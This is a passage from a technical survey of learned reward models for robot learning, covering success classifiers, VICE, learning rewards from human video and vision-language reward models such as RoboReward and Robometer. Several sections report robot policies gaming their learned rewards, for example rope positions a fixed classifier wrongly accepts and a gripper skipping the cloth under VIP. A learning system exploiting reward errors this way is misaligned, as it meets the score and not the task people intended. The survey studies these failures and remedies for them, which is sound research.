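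Xie and colleagues first tested FLO on a real robot arm. The 122 training tasks were different relative arrangements of two objects. Each task had about 25 successes and 45 failures, and there were 5,490 distinct images in all. The researchers placed the arm at random in every image so that its position could not help predict success. For each test, the robot received five pictures of an arrangement of objects that were not in the training data. It then used a video prediction model to search for movements whose predicted result the classifier would accept.

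FLO did much better across 20 tasks than methods that measure the distance between the current image and a success picture. A planner that compared pixels mostly chose actions to match the arm's position in the picture, without regard to the objects. The planner or the video model caused about half of FLO's failures at a single arrangement. Unfamiliar extra objects on the table were the most common cause of classifier errors.

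Two simulated tests used reinforcement learning or a similar search instead of video planning. In one, a gripper arranged a string of pearls into a shape after training on 360 other shapes. In the other, an agent in a first-person game world had to walk to a particular object.

| Reward | Rope: median error over 30 shapes | Navigation: success over 45 trials |
|---|---|---|
| FLO | 0.27 | 77.8% |
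| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Distance between compressed images | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| True distance to the goal shape | 0.16 | not tested |

The navigation result is weaker evidence of learning new goals, because all the target objects had appeared in training and only their combinations and positions were new. A person judged whether each trial succeeded because the researchers found it hard to write a formula for success.

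### Exploiting a fixed classifier

In most of the rope tasks where FLO performed poorly, the learner still got a high reward. It had found rope positions that the classifier wrongly accepted as successes, so a better search would not have helped.

A classifier can do well on test images and still have this problem. Its accuracy is an average over images like those in the training set, but a learner searches for the highest score anywhere it can reach. If a rope can take a million distinguishable positions and the classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of them, there are 100 false successes, and the learner needs to find only one that is easier to reach than the real goal. FLO's 11,800 rope images covered few of the positions that a search could produce.

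The threshold removes uncertain false successes but not confident ones. Because FLO's classifier doesn't change while the policy trains, the learner keeps getting rewarded whenever it repeats behavior that the classifier mistakes for success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure examples cover the entire state space, which is rarely possible with camera images.

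### Turning the learner's states into failures

Xie and colleagues suggested retraining the classifier on states the learner visits. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a method that does this, called VICE. Each round, VICE adds the learner's latest states to the training data as failures. If the learner finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that score falls in the next round and the learner has to try other states.

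The derivation starts from an event, e, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. VICE defines the reward as the logarithm of the event's probability:

r(s, a) = log P(e = 1 | s, a)

Certain success therefore earns 0, and a 10 per cent chance of success earns −2.30. The designer then chooses when the event should happen:

- ALL: at every step, as when balancing a pole. The probabilities multiply, so the rewards add up, and the problem becomes ordinary maximum entropy reinforcement learning.
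- AT: at one particular time, such as the end of the run.
- ANY: at least once, at any time.

For ANY, the value of an action comes from

Q(s, a) = log [p + (1 − p) × E(exp V(s′))]

where p is the probability that the event happens now and exp V(s′) is the probability that it happens later. Suppose a robot can hover near its goal, with a 0.5 chance of success at each of three steps, or take a route with chances of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. Under ALL, hovering is far better, at 0.125 against about 0.0001. Under ANY, the other route is better, at 0.99 against 0.875. In a test where a simulated arm threw a block, ANY brought the block closer to the goal at its nearest point, 0.25 against 0.36, though results varied widely between runs.

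The event probability must still be estimated from the success examples. By Bayes' rule, P(s, a | e = 1) is proportional to P(e = 1 | s, a) × P(s, a). If P(s, a) is uniform, a model that makes the examples probable also gives the event probability, up to a constant. The gradient for fitting such a model, p_θ, raises its probability on the examples and lowers it on the model's own samples, much like the learning rule for maximum entropy IRL. VICE trains a policy to supply those samples and uses AIRL's discriminator, with p_θ(s, a) in place of exp(f(s, a)). VICE is therefore essentially AIRL with isolated success states in place of whole demonstrations. The derivation is approximate because it assumes the policy visits all states equally often. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the failures the discriminator trains on.

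They compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy, and with reinforcement learning on a true success signal. The table shows the final distance to the goal with the ALL version, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
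| Pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. VICE beat the true reward signal on two tasks. That signal was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, so it gave no guidance until the learner happened to reach the goal, whereas VICE's reward increased on the way there. But VICE needed thousands of examples for pushing, while FLO needs five for a new task once it has trained on others.

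### Asking a person

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed by having a person label some of the robot's images. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person the image with the highest success score since the last query, and the person says whether the task is complete. The robot picks the highest-scoring image because a learner can exploit false successes but not false failures. If the person confirms success, the robot adds the image to the success examples.

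Tests on a real robot arm used 80 success pictures per task, 25 to 75 questions, and 90 minutes to 4 hours of practice. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Method | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

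The two remedies complement each other. VICE uses everything the robot does but cannot recognise a new kind of success, while the questions provide reliable labels for only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A classifier can accept any of them, whereas a single goal image would have sent the robot to the same slot every time.

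### When success counts as failure

VICE labels every state the robot visits as a failure, including the goal. This does limited harm with an ideal classifier, which scores each state by D = p/(p + q), where p is the state's share of the success pictures and q is its share of the robot's time. Suppose all the pictures show one state. That state scores 0.91 if the robot spends a tenth of its time there and 0.5 if it spends all its time there, while states missing from the pictures score 0. With few pictures, a real classifier can learn to separate the robot's successes from the person's by details such as the lighting, as GAIL's discriminator did.

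Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the learner's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let R be the average loss from labelling a set of states as failures. The contribution of the real failures is then

(1 − η) × R(real failures) = R(learner's states) − η × R(success examples)

If η is 0.3 and the two losses on the right are 0.5 and 1.2, the real failures account for 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.14. The classifier can minimise this quantity without knowing which of the learner's states were successes. The correction improved GAIL's imitation by a large margin on robot tasks with camera images. It requires a value for η, although the learner's success rate changes during training.

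Early in training, before the learner has any successes, an accurate success classifier can give it as little guidance as an overly accurate discriminator. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, show that standard ways of smoothing the classifier can create false peaks instead. Their method fits the classifier twice for each state, once with the state added as a success and once with it added as a failure. The reward is

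r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

where p₁ is the first classifier's probability of success and p₀ is the second's probability of failure. If the classifier treats every state separately, a state that is missing from the success examples and has N visits gets a reward of 1/(N + 2). That is 0.5 before the first visit and 0.1 after eight, so the learner has a reason to explore. Fitting two classifiers for every state would be too slow, so MURAL uses meta-learning to approximate them. It solved navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier methods found difficult or impossible.

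### Learning without a separate reward

Eysenbach and colleagues do without a success classifier for single states. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether an action will lead to success later. If w = C/(1 − C), the correct predictions satisfy

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) P(success | s) + γ E[w(s′, a′)]

RCE trains C towards 1 on the success examples and towards γw′/(1 + γw′) on the learner's own states, where γ is the discount factor and w′ is the current prediction for the next step. A state that isn't predicted to lead to success has a target of 0. With γ = 0.99, a state followed by one with w′ = 1 has a target of about 0.5, so RCE doesn't treat all the learner's states as complete failures.

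With 200 success examples per task, RCE beat VICE, Xu and Denil's method and several others on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object from a bin, while the other methods made no progress on either task. In all seven tasks, the learner received measured positions instead of images. RCE also learned three simpler tasks from images, but all the methods struggled to learn the harder tasks from images.

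Even without a reward classifier, a learner can exploit errors in its own estimates of future reward. Ablett and colleagues found this when they added simple practice tasks to example-based control. Their learner gets examples of success at the main task and at reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, and it switches between these tasks during practice. The reward is 1 for the success examples and 0 for everything the learner does. The varied practice helped exploration, but it also led the learner to value some states more highly than success itself. In a block-stacking task, one policy aimed for a position where it gripped both blocks at once.

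Their remedy, value-penalised auxiliary control from examples (VPACE), adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ E[max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²]

Q_max is the average estimated value of the success examples, Q_min is the lowest possible total reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a successful state forever is worth 100, so an estimate of 120 for any other state must be an error.

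Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, and on two real tasks. In the real tasks, a robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, using 50 examples for each main and practice task. The same method without the practice tasks and the penalty learned neither. The penalty mattered most on the harder block tasks and made no difference on several easier tasks.

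Adding full demonstrations to VPACE's examples lowered its best performance on two hard block tasks. Ablett and colleagues suggest that the learner then got as much reward for intermediate states as for finishing the task. The learner failed to learn either task from a true success signal without examples. These results favour success examples over richer data, but they don't show that VPACE would work from ordinary photographs. The examples were lists of measured positions, and the real robot located objects with printed markers.

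### Success classifiers in use

Robotics laboratories now commonly use success classifiers, including fixed ones. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, offers both a fixed classifier and VICE. A later system from some of the same researchers, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses a fixed classifier. For each task, the researchers typically collected 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes. They added more images where the classifier made mistakes, and its accuracy was generally above 95 per cent.

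The robot also had 20 to 30 demonstrations for most tasks, and a person could take over when it went wrong. It reached a 100 per cent success rate on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Cloning from a similar amount of human data succeeded 29 per cent of the time at inserting a memory card and 2 per cent of the time at fitting a timing belt.

This contrasts with Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier, which failed on all three of their tasks. The deliberately collected failures probably help, as do the demonstrations and corrections, which keep the robot close to sensible behaviour. Cropping the images around the task also leaves fewer irrelevant details to exploit. So a fixed classifier can work under close supervision, but a robot searching freely for high scores would have more chances to find the classifier's errors.

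The approach was still in use in September 2026, when *PAKT* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gave a reward of 1 only when the classifier's score exceeded 0.85. FLO's main advantage is that it needs just five pictures. That matters less in a laboratory that can collect 1,200 images in five minutes than it would to someone at home who wanted to give a robot a new goal every day.

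Policies can still exploit larger reward models. In a drawer-opening test, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training on large pretrained visual rewards increased successes, but also increased failures involving the wrong object. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a reward that is accurate on existing recordings may become unreliable once a policy starts optimising it.

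## Inferring a goal from raw video

Photographs of success show only the end of a task, while video also shows the steps that led to it. People have already filmed huge amounts of cooking, cleaning and repair work, so a robot that could learn from such footage might need few demonstrations of its own. But video lacks much of what a remote-controlled demonstration records, including the motor commands. The person has hands where the robot has a gripper, and the camera may be on the other side of the table. The images also don't show which changes the person wanted and which were incidental, such as a napkin that slid when the person reached across it.

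### Without the actions

One option is to guess the missing actions. In behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), the learner first practises without a goal and trains a network to predict which action took it from one state to the next. It then uses the network to label the demonstrations with actions and learns to copy them, so it has the same compounding errors as ordinary behavioural cloning.

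Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, changed GAIL so that it doesn't need the actions. Their method, GAIfO, assumes that the reward depends on a state and the state that follows it, r(s, s′). A policy's value then depends only on how often it causes each transition:

ρ_π(s, s′) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The rest of the derivation follows Ho and Ermon's, with these transition frequencies in place of the occupancy measure. The policy has to minimise the largest lead that any reward of the form r(s, s′) could give the expert, after a penalty on the reward. With GAIL's penalty, the problem becomes

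min over π, max over D of: E_expert[log D(s, s′)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

where D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. Training is the same as in GAIL, with the next state in place of the action.

Pairs of consecutive states contain information that single states lack. For example, a robot walking clockwise around a table passes through the same positions as one walking anticlockwise, so only the transitions show the direction.

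GAIfO can't distinguish two policies that cause the same transitions equally often. Suppose action a always leads to state B, action b always leads to state C, and action c leads to either with equal probability. An expert who always chooses c causes the same transitions as a learner that chooses a or b with equal probability. Gripping a fork gently and gripping it hard also look the same if the recorded state leaves out force. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the world as the expert, whatever actions it takes. The ambiguity matters if the person cared about the actions themselves, for example, if they wanted to use little effort.

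In simulated control tasks, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which was given the actions. BCO did very well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly at hopping and walking. When the demonstrations were images, GAIfO fell short of the expert but matched a policy trained on images with the true reward, so the shortfall probably came from the difficulty of learning from images rather than from the missing actions.

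### Other bodies and other views

The demonstrations in those tests came from trained policies controlling the same kind of body as the learner's. If the demonstrations were videos of a person, the discriminator could separate expert from learner just by detecting a human hand, an extreme case of an irrelevant feature.

A time-contrastive network (TCN) turns each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of frames close in time and pushes apart those of frames further apart. If several cameras film the task, training can also pull together the embeddings of frames that show the same moment from different sides, so that the embedding doesn't depend on the viewpoint. At each step, the robot earns more reward the closer its embedding is to the demonstrator's at that step, so it has to keep pace with the demonstrator. TCN did badly at hopping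 and walking in tests by Torabi and colleagues.

Keeping pace makes little sense when the bodies differ. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one by one. Their method uses temporal cycle-consistency to match moments by how far the task has advanced:

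1. Take frame t of one video and compare its embedding with every frame of a second video, which may show a different body. Average the second video's embeddings, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−d²), where d is its distance from frame t.
2. Compare this average with every frame of the original video in the same way, which gives a probability βₖ of returning to frame k.
3. Calculate the expected return frame, μ = Σ βₖk, and penalise (μ − t)².

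If the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, the search would return on average to the middle of the video. For frame 20 of a video numbered from 0 to 100, the penalty would be (50 − 20)², or 900. To reduce it, the encoder has to represent something that changes as the task advances and that both videos share. After training, the reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the final frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale.

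Zakka and colleagues tested this on a simulated sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long as the longest stick's. For each body, they trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, then trained a policy on the resulting reward. These policies learned faster than policies trained with TCN or a classifier of final frames, and in some cases faster than policies trained on the true reward, which was given only at the end of a run. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push an object, using a reward from an encoder trained on real videos of people. They did not train policies on a real robot.

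XIRL needs many videos of the one task it is learning. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a single reward for many tasks. Their domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD) looks at two videos and estimates the probability R that they show the same task. Training maximises

E[log R(d, d⁺) + log(1 − R(d, d⁻))]

where d⁺ shows the same task as d, and d⁻ shows a different one. Each video may show a person or a robot, so recognising the body doesn't give away the answer.

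The human videos came from Something-Something-V2, a dataset of about 221,000 short clips labelled with 174 basic actions. Chen and colleagues added 120 robot demonstrations for each of three tasks in simulation, or 80 for each of two tasks on a real arm. To perform a new task, the robot receives one human video of it. A video prediction model predicts the results of many action sequences, DVD scores each predicted result against the human video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

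| Method | Unseen tasks, simulation | Familiar task, new scene, real arm | Unseen task, new scene, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20.4% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cloned policy that also sees the human video | 15.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DVD, robot videos only | 32.7% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| DVD with 6 human tasks | 44.1% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| DVD with 9 human tasks | 55.1% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
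| DVD with 12 human tasks | 46.0% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Human videos clearly helped, but adding videos of more tasks did not always raise success further. Success was highest with nine tasks in simulation and six on the real arm, though with only 20 trials per result, chance could explain much of the difference between six and twelve. The largest gain was on turning a tap, where success rose from 1 per cent without human videos to 53 per cent with nine tasks. The cloned policy repeated one movement whatever task the video showed. Chen and colleagues tested only coarse movements, such as closing a door or pushing a box of tissues.

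### What the person did in passing

DVD learns from labels such as "closing something", so a person has already decided which effect mattered. Without a label, the goal in a single video can be ambiguous even if the robot tracks every object perfectly. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) describe someone who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may have been in the way.

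Their program splits the video into segments in which one object moves, and notes any subgoal that each movement achieved, such as "crackers in storage". It then checks whether the movement also cleared a path for a later one. If it did not, the subgoal was probably intended. If it did, the program compares the two explanations by how efficiently the movement served each of them:

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−C(path) − C(end → g)) / exp(−C(start → g))

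C(path) is the cost of the movement the person made. The other two terms are the lowest costs of achieving g from where the object ended up and from where it started, respectively.

When the movement achieved both goals, C(end → g) is zero for each and C(path) is the same, so only C(start → g) differs. The goal that required the longer movement is therefore more probable. Suppose each 10 centimetres costs 1 and the person moved the box 30 centimetres. The box entered the storage area after 10 centimetres and cleared the bowl's path after 28. With equal priors, "out of the way" is e^(2.8 − 1.0), or about 6, times as probable as "in storage". If the box had instead cleared the path after 5 centimetres and entered the storage area only at 30, "in storage" would be e^(3.0 − 0.5), or about 12, times as probable as "out of the way". As with subtracting log Z, a goal that is easy to satisfy by accident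 gets a lower score.

Finally, the program drops subgoals that were only steps towards later ones. For example, if the bowl goes onto the stove and then back to the table, the program drops the subgoal of having the bowl on the stove and keeps the goal of having cooked food.

The test set in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* had 96 videos of 24 tasks in a mock kitchen. In each task, an object blocked one step of cooking soup or tinned meat. In half of the tasks, the place it was moved to was part of the goal. In the table, precision is the share of predicted subgoals that were correct, and recall is the share of real subgoals that the method found.

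| Method | Precision | Recall | Whole goal correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Every subgoal achieved along the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Graphical model of actions and goals | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Efficiency of the path, without "out of the way" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Full method | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

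Considering why an object moved helped considerably, though the full method still got more than half of the goals wrong. In a demonstration on a real robot, the person in the video moved a box of sugar out of the way. The box was not blocking anything in the robot's kitchen, so the robot left it alone and cooked the meat.

The method assumes that the demonstrator moves in a way that makes the goal clear. It also needs a list of possible subgoals and a reliable tracker for every object. The only kind of incidental movement it recognises is clearing a path, so it would not explain the napkin that slid.

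### Learning progress from kitchen videos

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, do without the list of subgoals and learn a progress reward from the order of frames. Their network receives three images from one video: a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j between them. It has to predict how far along j is:

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

Frame 30 is halfway between frames 10 and 50, so its δ is 0.5. The network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so its output can reflect uncertainty when the camera shakes or a movement repeats. The reward is μ − 0.4H, where H is the entropy of the distribution, so uncertainty lowers the reward.

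A robot that is still learning produces images unlike any in the expert videos, and the network may wrongly rate them as progress. PROGRESSOR therefore keeps training the network while the robot practices, using a correction that Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. For the robot's own images, the new target is 0.9 times the current estimate, so an estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72. The network also continues to train on expert videos, which keeps the estimates from falling for images that resemble expert progress.

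PROGRESSOR did better than TCN, GAIL and an earlier ranking method on most of six simulated manipulation tasks. In drawer opening and hammering, it overtook them within a tenth of the training budget. Push-back helped most with door opening and hammering. In a simple reaching task, the robot succeeded early and then got worse with more training, probably because push-back kept lowering the reward for behaviour that was already correct. GAIL has the same fault when it treats successful runs as failures.

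These simulated tests used videos of simulated robots. For the real robot, Ayalew and colleagues trained the network on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person cooking videos. The robot then learned four tasks from 40 demonstrations each, half of them failures. Its policy was cloned from these demonstrations, with more weight on the steps that the network scored highly. On average, it succeeded more often than policies trained with equal weights or with scores from two earlier video models. This robot did not practise, so push-back was not used. The experiments therefore don't show that PROGRESSOR can correct a reward learned from human video while a robot optimises it.

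PROGRESSOR also assumes that a task advances steadily, so it is unsuitable for repetitive movements such as walking. *ProgAgent* (2026) reuses the progress estimate, but pushes the predictions for the learner's behaviour towards zero progress and high uncertainty.

### Rewarding the motion of objects

People in kitchen videos often hesitate or do something else halfway through a task. If someone stops for 100 frames to answer the phone, a method that measures the time left will treat every earlier frame as 100 frames further from the goal. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) avoids this by judging one step at a time.

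Their method finds videos of a task, such as opening a microwave, in EPIC-KITCHENS and a similar collection called Ego4D. Existing vision models locate the relevant object and track points on it. A network then learns to predict where each point will move next, given the image and the fraction of the task completed. When the robot makes an attempt, the program compares the predicted motion with what the points actually did:

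r = Σ max(cos θₚ, 0), scaled to lie between 0 and 1

where θₚ is the angle between the predicted and observed motion of point p. A point that moves in the predicted direction contributes 1, one that is 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and one that moves sideways or backwards contributes nothing. The formula ignores how far the point moved.

At first these positive rewards caused survival bias, and the robot kept moving the object instead of finishing the task. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, which made the reward for each step negative unless the motion matched perfectly.

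In the real-robot tests, a policy cloned from ten demonstrations supplied the basic movements, and reinforcement learning added corrections during 100 practice runs, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The baseline was VIP, a general model that scores an image by how close in time it appears to be to a goal image. The success rates below are averages over three training runs with 20 trials each.

| Task | Cloned policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with point-motion reward |
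|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practice with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run, it learned to skip grasping the cloth and move its gripper straight to where the fold should end, because VIP responded to the robot's position instead of the cloth. VIP also rewarded an attempt in which the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. The point-motion reward gave that attempt no reward because the microwave door had not moved.

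The comparison favours the point-motion network in one respect, because it trains on one task at a time, while VIP is a single model for many tasks. The microwave results also varied widely between runs. In simulation, where the robot could practise for 300,000 steps, the two rewards did equally well at opening a cabinet. The point-motion reward did better on the microwave task, where it also beat RoboReward, a general vision-language reward model.

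### Copying the video instead

A robot can also copy a person's movements from video without inferring a reward. A common method, retargeting, tracks the person's hand and converts its path into movements for the robot. This fails when the robot's body can't follow that path, or when a small difference in finger shape changes how the hand touches the object. *HERMES* (2025) found that retargeting alone could not complete its tasks because it did not capture the contact between hand and object.

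*Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tests both approaches on a four-fingered robot hand. Replaying the person's fingertip movements mostly failed, even when the object was in the same place as in the video. The researchers then rewarded the hand for making the object's tracked points move as they had in that one video, and let it learn corrections to the replay. After about an hour of practice, it could open a small music box. Over four tasks, the method did 2.64 times as well as imitation without practice. Much of this gain may come from the practice, but the object-based reward also did 2.1 times as well as common alternatives on three of the tasks. The researchers manually chose which finger movements the robot could adjust in each task.

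*X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) has the robot practise in a simulator. It rebuilds the scene from one human video, rewards a simulated arm for moving the objects along the same paths, and uses the successful runs to train a policy that works from camera images. Over five real tasks, it made about 30 per cent more progress on average than the methods it was compared with, including ones that copied hand movements. It also matched behaviour cloning from remote-controlled demonstrations with a tenth of the data collection time. Copying the hand's path relative to the object did well in the kitchen tasks, where the person and the robot moved in similar ways, but failed where the robot could not reproduce the person's movements.

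*ImMimic* (2025) trains a policy directly on a mixture of human and robot data and shows the same pattern. Human video helped more when the person's converted actions were close to the robot's, regardless of how much the robot's hand looked like a human one.

The two approaches are also merging. *From Human Videos to Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Data* (2026) describes a shift from copying whole hand movements to using only the parts of a video that suit the robot. In DexH2R, for example, the robot learns corrections to retargeted movements. DexH2R improved on the best earlier results by 40 per cent, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

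Inferring a reward worked measurably better than copying the demonstrations when the robot had few of them, could not move as the person did, and had a simulator or an hour of safe practice. The evidence doesn't settle which approach is better when human video is plentiful. *HandMimicX* (2026) cites EgoScale, a policy pretrained directly on human video, whose error in predicting hand movements fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. Lower error correlated with better performance on real robots. Guzey and colleagues, Dan and colleagues, and Verghese and Atkeson did not include a policy of this kind in their experiments.

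## General reward models that judge robot videos

Most of the rewards described so far belong to a single task, so a new task calls for new demonstrations, pictures or videos, and usually for more training. FLO reduced this to five pictures of success and DVD to one human video, but somebody still had to supply a visual example of each new goal. A general reward model needs only a one-sentence instruction to specify the goal, such as "put the fork to the right of the plate". It takes the instruction and a video of a robot, and outputs a score. The same model scores every task without retraining. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to evaluate robots.

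Many of these methods start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from huge collections of images and text and can answer questions about a video. It can already recognise objects such as forks and plates, so the extra training only has to teach it to judge how well robots perform tasks.

The instruction specifies much of what a demonstration leaves open. A recording of someone laying a fork fitted three different goals, and the sentence above picks out one of them. The model is given the goal instead of having to infer it from a person's actions. It has to infer whether the video meets that goal and, if not, how far the robot got.

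The reward model still has to infer part of the goal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that language can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks. The instruction about the fork doesn't mention the butter or how close to the plate the fork should lie, so the score depends on how the model's training data happened to treat such details.

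### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

A reward model has to recognise failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made synthetic failures from these successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which the video meets in part because the robot did move the pepper. It might also be to clean the pot, which the video does not meet at all.
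- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot had completed only part of the task.

Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model removed examples whose score did not match the video. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

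Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. Policies learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the true reward, whether the score had five levels or was continuous. Policies trained on a learned success-or-failure signal did much worse. Lee and colleagues also trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the performance of the resulting policy. This supports testing reward models on recordings before using them. However, the comparison included a model with no reward training, so it provides little evidence about whether accuracy can distinguish between two good models.

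The full training set had 45,072 scored episodes, including real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had scored. Lee and colleagues used it to train two RoboReward models, which are versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose labels a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.892 for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. However, its error reached 1.39 on one two-armed robot. Newer models have overtaken it. *FLORA* (2026) reports errors of 0.400 for its own reward model and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, which has no special training for this task.

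Removing the synthetic failures from the smaller model's training data raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena episodes, where the failures were real, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the synthetic failures and 0.797 without). The benefit therefore appeared on the part of the benchmark whose failures were generated the same way as those in the training data. Real mistakes on other robots might look different.

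The real-robot test used a robot arm and two tasks that the reward models had not been trained on. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, before and after reinforcement learning with each source of reward.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
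| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came close to the human reward on the drawer task but not on the monkey task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, was less accurate than RoboReward on the benchmark, with an error of 0.906, and also produced weaker policies.

### Robometer: comparing two videos

Failed attempts are plentiful in robotics. It is hard to say how much progress a robot had made at each moment of a failed attempt, but much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model around such comparisons. They trained it on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many unscored failures.

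During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal lengths stop it from using duration as a clue to quality. The training loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

- The progress loss compares the model's estimate for each frame of the first video with a target. For frame t of an expert video with T frames, the target is t/T.
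- The success loss trains the model to output 1 for the last frame of an expert video and 0 for the earlier ones.
- The preference loss trains the model to pick the video that better carries out the instruction.

Some training pairs contrast an expert video with a failed attempt, and others contrast the right task with a different one. A third kind creates an artificial failure by playing an expert video forward to some point and then backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The progress targets fall during the reversed part. After training, the model can score a single video frame by frame.

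Liang and colleagues measured what each part contributed, using 976 new recordings from three universities. One measure is the correlation between a frame's score and its position in a successful video. The other is how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | Correlation with frame order | Ranking of attempts |
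|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preferences added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts also added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking became twice as good, while the correlation with frame order barely changed. A model can therefore score very well on the frame-order test and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

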